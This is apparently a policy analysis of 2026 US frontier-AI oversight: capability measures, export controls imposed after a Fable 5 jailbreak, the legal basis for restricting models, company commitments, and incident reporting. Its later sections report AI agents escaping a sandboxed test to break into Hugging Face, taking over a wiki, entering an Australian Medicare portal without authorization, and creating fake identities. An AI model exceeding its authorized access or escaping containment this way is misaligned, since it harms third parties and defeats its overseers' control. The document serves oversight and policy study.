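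Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

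| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Companies could also cheat on the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

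Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models goals that people did not intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make the models companies build more dangerous.

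Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down, think perplexity limits would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance. But they warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and capabilities could jump if somebody stole those methods or a company broke the agreement. They also find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could build smarter systems despite the limit.

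Kaplan's measures relate more directly to the danger, but they require more judgment. Whether testers find that a model can evade monitoring depends partly on how hard they try to make it do so. If governments wrote such measures into law, officials would gain some of the discretion that opponents of a ban fear.

A temporary pause can work with an imperfect measure, because officials can revise the measure and let companies resume, but a permanent ban with 20-year prison sentences needs a threshold that developers can recognize before they cross it. The measures that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed track how capable models are becoming, but none marks the point at which a model becomes superintelligent.

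## Can a president restrict a model without new law?

A president can restrict a model in practice without new law, though no court has decided whether existing law allows it. In June 2026, the Trump administration cut off public access to two frontier models with a letter from the Commerce Secretary that relied on a 2018 export law. Two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to hold back another release, and OpenAI agreed. Congress would still have to pass a law to ban superintelligence or to create the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act.

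### The restrictions of June to August 2026

| Date | What happened | Who decided | Claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Commerce required a license for foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic shut both off for everyone | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations |
| June 26 | Commerce let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 | Lutnick | Same |
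| June 26 | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None, because it was a request |
| June 30 | Commerce withdrew the controls; access returned on July 1 | Lutnick | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations |
| July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public | OpenAI, according to the White House | None |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it | Agencies named in Executive Order 14409 | Executive Order 14409 |

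Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group working on cyber defense, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that bypassed some of its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Senior officials asked Dario Amodei to withdraw the models voluntarily, and he refused, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

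Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The company now needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

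The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

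Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it published its results. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. However, the warning came from one of Anthropic's main investors, which had little reason to invent a problem.

White House officials at first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. Lutnick eventually accepted much less. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic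 model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls four days later, but reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic did not meet its commitments.

OpenAI had planned an open release of GPT-5.6 but limited the release at the White House's request, in consultation with the president's science office and the National Cyber Director's office. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default". CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, ran more tests, and about two weeks later OpenAI released the models to the public. Axios reported that the administration had approved the release. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

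The administration shared a draft of its voluntary framework with the leading developers in July. It reportedly finished the text in early August but would not make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early November, it still refused to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

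Executive Order 14409 had put the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security in charge of frontier models, with Commerce only advising them. But Commerce had the export powers, so Lutnick made the decisions that bound Anthropic. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, clashed over the response, and that Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two House members from each party had to ask Lutnick who would decide whether to restore access.

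### How an export control reached American users

If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, export law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners for this purpose.

Commerce can impose a license requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public comment. It has often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was broader, covering every foreigner in the world.

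Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that concern. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using the regulation to restrict people from every country. The House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

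A larger legal problem is that chatbot users may not receive any controlled technology. A model's weights are the easiest part to treat as technology, because anybody who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never get the weights; they send a prompt to a server and receive an answer. A control on weights alone would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not its ordinary users.

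Commerce could argue instead that some of the answers are controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain products, and detailed instructions for using a cyberweapon might qualify. But Lutnick had restricted the models themselves, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that his letter did not specify any such answers or products.

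The last and broadest theory is that giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export. Commerce had previously taken nearly the opposite view. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the customer did not receive the source code or underlying technology. It also said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology does not count as receiving it.

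Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can copy some of the original's abilities without seeing its weights, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But under the regulations, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Harvard Law Review argues that distillation should be treated the same way.

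In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power now. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

Commerce therefore had a fairly good case for restricting the weights and a weak one for cutting off ordinary users. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, before the letter was public. He thought a ban on all foreign access would require Commerce to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

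### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

A president can use other laws, but they are no better suited to stopping a model. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows restrictions on many transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency, and the Treasury already uses it to limit some cloud services for Russia. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from the act, and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify. Harvard Law Review describes the act as an even weaker legal basis than export law.

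The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to collect safety reports, gives the president three powers that could matter here:

- **Demanding information.** The government can require a company to answer questions and hand over records when it needs them to administer the act. This could help officials find out about a dangerous model.
- **Setting priorities.** The president can make a company fill orders for national defense before its other orders. A company might have to provide a model to the military ahead of its commercial customers.
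- **Allocating resources.** The president can direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities to promote national defense. A government lawyer might argue that this includes reserving a new model for power companies and hospitals.

The Defense Production Act's allocation power comes closest to restricting a release, but Congress limited its use in civilian markets. Before controlling the general distribution of a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. These conditions suit a shortage of steel or medical masks, but not a model that a company can offer to more people by renting more computers and that is dangerous because it is too widely available. The act contains no express power to ban a product because it is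 dangerous.

### Why Anthropic could not rely on the order's disclaimer

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. The disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models and does not affect export controls. The order's text in the Federal Register also preserves agencies' existing powers and states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, as executive orders usually do. Anthropic therefore could not enforce the disclaimer in court.

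Companies normally challenge an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that law's rules on public comment and court review. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. It is much harder to win by showing only that the department explained its decision badly or misjudged the evidence.

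Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5 and had developers in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23, arguing that the directive went beyond the export act and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes, so the judge never ruled on whether the directive was legal.

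Anthropic was not a party to that lawsuit. It had good reason to negotiate, since talks restored its models in 18 days and a court case could have taken months. Other developers will probably negotiate too. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because the government had not formally ordered it to do anything.

### Free speech and major questions

Even if a law appears to authorize the government to approve models, the First Amendment may limit how officials use that authority. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak. To challenge an approval requirement on this ground, a developer would have to persuade a court that releasing a model involves speech.

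The closest earlier case also involved an export rule. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement to get a license before publishing an encryption program. A federal district court agreed that the program's source code was speech. But according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the appeals court's later decision did not extend that protection to code that only a machine reads, and the case ended without a binding precedent. The paper concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people create with it, but not its weights.

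Mark and Scher favor restricting dangerous models, and they expect courts to accept a well-designed approval system. They distinguish it from a ban on publishing AI research, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The Supreme Court set out conditions for milder restraints in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. It required the censor to decide quickly and justify any ban in court, and it required the reviewing court to rule promptly. If the same conditions applied to AI models, Lutnick's letter would fall short because it had no expiration date and did not provide for a hearing. The emergency process in the FRONTIER Act would come closer to meeting them.

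The First Amendment might also protect a developer from informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats against private companies to punish or suppress speech. If an official threatened export controls unless a developer changed its model's political answers, the developer could rely on that decision. The decision would be less useful if the official asked the developer to delay a release because of the model's hacking abilities.

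The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), is a more serious obstacle to a permanent system. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before making decisions of vast economic and political importance. Mark and Scher think Congress would therefore have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for frontier models.

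The government would answer that Congress gave the Commerce Department power over emerging technologies, and that judges usually defer to presidents on national security. This argument could succeed in defending a short restriction on two models after a specific warning. It would be weaker for a rule requiring approval for every new frontier model, because Congress has debated such rules for years without passing one.

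### Is this licensing?

The administration denies that it approves models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC that companies did not have to meet officials or submit models for testing, and that developers alone decided when and how widely to release their models. In this view, Commerce responded to a specific security problem at Anthropic and withdrew its controls once the company had dealt with it. Commerce's spokesman emphasized how quickly the department had acted. The administration could add that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 without a legal order.

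Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". He argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one", he writes. He thinks OpenAI agreed to the government's request partly because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

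Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, came to the same conclusion from the other side of politics. He argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that Executive Order 14409 had really created an involuntary approval system whose requirements nobody, including the administration, knew. Ball was about to take a job at OpenAI, which had an interest in fewer restrictions, but the administration's changing demands on Anthropic support his criticism.

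A voluntary program can also pressure companies without any threat. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy points out that the government's test is classified, so a developer has to take part to learn whether its model is covered. Reddy thinks that, after the events of June, developers are unlikely to ignore the framework even though nothing forces them to join.

Lutnick's letter was licensing because it required a license for foreign users of Fable and Mythos. In practice, it applied to Americans too. The GPT-5.6 request is harder to call licensing because OpenAI could legally have refused. But Amodei had refused a request earlier that month and received a binding order within days. After that, a developer would have to be very confident to treat the next request as optional.

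It is less clear whether a general licensing system exists. One person told CNBC that companies would need explicit government approval for the partners who receive new models early, but the White House official's statement contradicts this. Reading the framework could settle the question, but the administration has not published it. Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since attackers could learn from them, but that does not explain why they would also withhold how long a review lasts, who makes the decision, or what happens to a developer that declines.

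The secrecy also affects other governments, such as Britain's, whose AI Security Institute depends on early access to American models. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action over Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to one president having that power in secret, without rules. For example, officials could choose the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that they have done anything like this, but outsiders could not easily find out as long as the list of partners stays secret.

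Anthropic's position is close to Conner's. The company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States has no trusted way to evaluate models and no proportionate response when it finds a problem. If Commerce had been able to order Anthropic to fix the jailbreak within a few days, it might not have needed to cut off every foreign user.

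### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some critics suspected that Commerce had singled out Anthropic because the company was already fighting the Pentagon. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated when Commerce imposed its controls in June. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, though they treated OpenAI more gently.

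The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

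These cases are about whether the government can exclude a supplier from government work. Neither court decided whether officials can stop a company from releasing a model to the public. Anthropic was already under the designation when it released Fable 5 in June.

The rulings may still influence a future case about releases. The California decision suggests that a developer could defeat a restriction by proving that officials meant to punish its speech. The appeals court's decision suggests that judges may accept the government's view of a security risk when they see no such motive. A company that challenged an export order would want evidence about why officials restricted its model but not similar ones, which the House members asked Lutnick to explain.

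### Publication, a court test or a statute

The quickest way to learn whether the system is voluntary would be for the administration to publish the framework, which it could do at any time while leaving out the classified tests. Under a voluntary framework, a developer could decline and lose only the program's benefits. If the framework instead called for Commerce to consider export controls whenever a developer declined, Conner and Ball would be right. But publication would not establish whether Commerce can lawfully treat access to a model as an export.

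A court could decide that question only if a restriction lasted long enough for a judge to rule, or if the company kept litigating after the government lifted it. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to happen again and to end before a court could rule. Lutnick's warning that Commerce might reconsider would help a company make that argument. Even if the government lost, it might still be able to restrict weights, foreign employees or particular kinds of answer.

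Congress could settle more than a court because it can decide what powers the president should have, as well as interpret existing ones. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clearer authority over foreign users. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require officials to follow the process it sets out when they restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed only the Remote Access Security Act, a developer that could not check its users' nationality might again have to cut off Americans to obey a rule about foreigners.

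## Are promises kept, and can governments tell?

Until Congress or the courts settle what a president can order, the American government, like most others, has to rely largely on companies' promises. Companies have publicly documented about half of what they promised the White House in 2023, and governments have few ways to check the rest. In the summer of 2026, the FBI learned about one break-in by OpenAI's agents from the victim. OpenAI told Australia about another break-in 84 days after it happened.

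### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to search their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their model weights from theft. Trump revoked Biden's executive order but did not undo these commitments.

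Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed it had done what the question described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest.

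The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all scored above 70%, so the developers of the most capable models did better than most.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which matters because a thief who has them can remove the model's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with a government, through their agreements with the American testing institute.

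The best average, 92%, was for helping people recognize AI-generated images and audio. Half the companies made no models that generate images or audio, and many of those companies passed automatically.

A zero in this study means that a company published no adequate evidence, not that it broke a promise. A company may guard its model weights well but not disclose how, since a description could help a thief. Companies had also never promised to publish most of the evidence that Wang and colleagues looked for. Scores can also be too high, because a company could earn a point for one helpful step while doing something else that undermined the same commitment. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to specify what counts as fulfilling them, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done.

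### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Anyone can check whether companies published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, and many missed the February 2025 deadline by a long way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then had no framework, including all three Chinese companies and the French company Mistral AI, which signed the Paris Call a year later.

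In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks that did exist. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and the Canadian company Cohere 8%.

The researchers deliberately set a high standard, and a young industry was bound to do badly against it. But they calculated that a company could have scored 54% just by copying, for each criterion, the best practice already in use at any of the 12 companies. Most frameworks were therefore much weaker than they needed to be.

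No company scored above 10% on looking for previously unidentified kinds of danger, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. On loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use. Many wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, which commits them to so little that a government could not show they had broken their promise.

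These grades measure what companies wrote, and a company with a good framework may not follow it. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document describing them. SaferAI disclosed a conflict of interest because it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

More recent checks have looked at one company in more depth. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that argument and some unpublished material behind it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The risk might still have been low, but a government reading only Anthropic's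 report could have been too confident of that.

### Promises that companies changed

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. xAI then released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and a month later published a final framework with no such thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that had become weaker without a clear explanation. Unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell whether it changed a commitment because it learned something or because it was no longer willing to keep it.

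The best-known change was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed the company to pause if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and the reasoning is sound within limits. But it was just as sound when Anthropic made the promise, so it also suggests that companies will tend to drop such promises once they become hard to keep. In November the Center for AI Safety cited the decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic can still pause, as its six-week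 training delay that month showed, but it now decides case by case.

California probably could not have used SB 53 to hold Anthropic to the old promise, because the company had written a separate compliance framework in December 2025. A company can keep its more ambitious commitments in a separate document from its enforceable ones.

### What the public institutes can see

CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain are the bodies best placed to check what companies say. Both need developers' consent to test unreleased models. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute in 2023, but Congress set aside no more than $10 million for the American one in the 2024 budget.

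The two institutes have published some of their results. They jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, and CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. The British institute also disclosed problems in its own tests in the summer of 2026. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted without authorization, and that one had created fake online identities to get into secure systems.

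These tests measure what a model can do, but not how its developer is running it. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before OpenAI released it to the public in July 2026. That month, agents using the Sol version took part in the Hugging Face break-in during one of OpenAI's own tests. They had weaker safeguards than the public version. OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so testing every model just before its release would not have covered it.

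### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also entered other companies' customer accounts and part of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

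The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | One internal team notices |
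| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI investigates an outage that the agents caused, makes repairs and resumes testing | The leaders in charge do not know how significant the message board is |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody notices |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken in | OpenAI does not realize that its agents did it |
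| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intruder affected OpenAI's data | Still unaware |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate | It connects its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | |

Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI worked out what had happened, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which cites Reuters. American officials could therefore have spent several days looking for a human attacker.

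OpenAI reported the incident quickly once it understood what had happened. A legal duty to report would have done little about its failure to notice earlier, because a company can report only what it has discovered. Even a 72-hour reporting period would probably have started on July 20, a week after the worst of the intrusion. An official with a right to see the warnings from May and June might have asked why the tests were continuing, but no American official had that right.

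Outsiders then learned a good deal. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published 91 pages after reading about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done. But OpenAI had asked the two nonprofits to examine only July 7 to 13. Most of what is known about the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June comes from the company itself, which has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

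OpenAI locked away the model responsible, delayed some training and postponed the release of its next model, Astra. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in late August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. A subpoena can force a company to hand over records, which neither testing institute can do, but Alabama's came about five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

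OpenAI also kept quiet about an incident earlier in 2026, when a group of its agents took over a German wiki. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, the company confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it in September, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. A duty to report would have been more useful here, if the law's definition of an incident covered such a takeover.

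### Eighty-four days in Australia

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of Australian healthcare entered restricted parts of a government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency concerned, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the delay.

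The damage seems to have been small. The website exists to publish statistics about groups of people, and neither side has found evidence that the model reached anyone's personal records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). OpenAI says the model saw statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese said it also wrote files to a government server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

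The delay in discovering the break-in is more worrying than the damage it did. On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident that warned Australians of the risks from AI agents. An OpenAI model had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier, but Services Australia did not hear of it until almost seven weeks after the notice. The government could warn about the Hugging Face break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced it, but had missed the one on its own website.

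The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to find out what its model had done, so the company did not necessarily withhold the news for that whole period. Officials in Canberra also caused some of the delay. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and text messages showing that they were slow to act after OpenAI contacted them. A faster warning from a company helps only if someone in government is responsible for receiving it and passing it on.

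### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, while the Hugging Face break-in was still in the news, Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders could examine that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic let in a team from METR first. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

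METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much a company's right to redact can matter. It covers how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and explain which findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers could see where evidence was missing but had to trust METR's account of what it showed.

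OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce have published detailed terms:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
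| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks |
| Question | Do models secretly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Do OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? |
| Redactions | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

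This is less than Altman promised. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance.

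In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four organizations but notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

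### Can assessors make up for weak public institutes?

The best argument for embedded assessors is that they can examine training and internal use, which the public institutes can't, as well as finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls this access essential because the Hugging Face incident began so early in development. Embedded assessors can also start quickly. METR was inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge, while a new government inspectorate would need a law, a budget and people with rare skills.

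METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report also suggests that assessors will publish findings a company dislikes. Governments already rely on assessors for expertise. METR notes that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the OpenAI incident in September.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks do not have the power to remove their supervisors.

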